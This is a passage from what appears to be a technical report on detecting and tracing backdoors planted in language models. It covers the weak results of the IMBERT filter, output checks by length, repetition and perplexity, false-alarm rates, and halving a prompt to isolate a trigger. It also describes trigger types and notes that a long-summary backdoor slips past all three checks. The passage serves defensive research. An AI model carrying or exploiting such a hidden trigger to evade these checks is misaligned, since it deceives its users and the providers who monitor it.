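Jiang and colleagues tested a filter called IMBERT, which deletes the tokens that receive the most attention. They gave it an advantage by supplying the exact number of tokens in the trigger. On the two completion datasets, it still removed only 8% to 13% of the trigger's tokens. Removing tokens at random would have caught about 3% to 4%, so the filter did better than chance. Its best result was 39%, on the Congressional bills with a Mars trigger.

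Part of the reason may be that IMBERT averages attention over all the layers, which could dilute a strong signal from a few heads. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in poisoned BERT models, the top 1% of attention heads gave trigger tokens an average weight of 0.89, compared with 0.08 for other tokens. Across all heads, the averages were 0.125 and 0.037. BERT also differs from generative models, which write text one token after another. In the generative models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger was unusually low, so a filter that deletes the most-attended tokens may miss the trigger.

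### Checking the output

A check on the output works whatever the trigger is. The simplest check is the length limit that the software usually sets. A provider can also apply the repetition and perplexity measures described earlier to the most recent text.

| Outcome | Length cap | Repetition check | Perplexity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Limits the cost if it runs long | Misses it | Catches it |
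| Repetition loop | Limits the cost | Catches it | Misses it |
| Non-termination | Limits the cost | Catches it only if the text loops | Catches it only if the text is gibberish |
| Very short or empty output | Misses it | Misses it | Unreliable |
| Unrelated text | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it |

The two content checks can work quickly. Suppose a provider checks the last 100 tokens and stops the model when more than half of the four-grams are repeats. If the earlier text has no repeats, a loop of a four-token phrase triggers the check after about 56 tokens. A model that would otherwise have reached the 16,384-token limit in Gao and colleagues' experiments would stop after less than 1% of that length. For gibberish, assume as before that normal text has a perplexity of 10 and random tokens 10,000. The perplexity of a 100-token window then passes 100 once about 34 of its tokens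 are random.

A provider could also send the request to another model so that the user still gets an answer. The second model is unlikely to have the same backdoor if a different developer trained it on different data. This would defeat a denial-of-service attack but add a short delay.

All of these checks sometimes stop good answers. A low length cap cuts off long reports and programs. The repetition check can flag song lyrics and tables, and the perplexity check can flag passwords and encoded data. The thresholds could depend on the request, for example by allowing more repetition in a table than in an essay.

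When triggers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. If a service answers a million requests a day, ten of which contain a trigger, a check that wrongly flags 1% of normal answers would raise about 10,000 false alarms for ten real ones. The check would also flag genuine loops that were not caused by a backdoor. These are still worth stopping, but they are not evidence of poisoning.

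The backdoor for longer summaries would pass all three checks. Its summaries are fluent, and the long ones in the training data averaged 157 tokens for lawsuits and 200 for news articles, below the caps used in the tests. To detect the backdoor, a provider would have to notice that users who asked for short summaries were getting long ones.

### Tracing a bad output back to its trigger

Degenerate text is easy to notice, but its trigger is very hard to find before the text appears. A tester who has never seen the trigger has to search billions of strings or hope that the model leaks it. Once the tester has a single prompt that produces gibberish, they only need to search that prompt.

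If the trigger is a short phrase, a tester can then find it quickly by cutting the prompt in half, keeping the half that still produces gibberish, and repeating. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about ten rounds. If the first cut splits the trigger, the tester can cut at a different point. Because sampling is random, the tester may have to run each piece several times. The tester should also run the same pieces on a clean model, in case the text itself is confusing. Once the trigger is known, the developer can use it for the kind of retraining that worked for Li and colleagues.

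Halving works less well for other triggers. It separates the parts of a trigger that is scattered through the text, and it shortens the input, which switches off a trigger based on length. If the trigger is a style, any piece that is long enough may activate the backdoor, so the tester at least learns that no particular phrase is responsible. A tester would have to change the wording, order and length of the prompt separately to find out which one matters.

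This approach depends on someone keeping the prompts that produced bad output. A provider that logs only the alarm, or deletes prompts to protect users' privacy, loses its best evidence. A person who runs a downloaded model may try a different question and never report the failure.

Waiting for the first activation is also too risky when the backdoor might run a harmful command instead of producing bad text.
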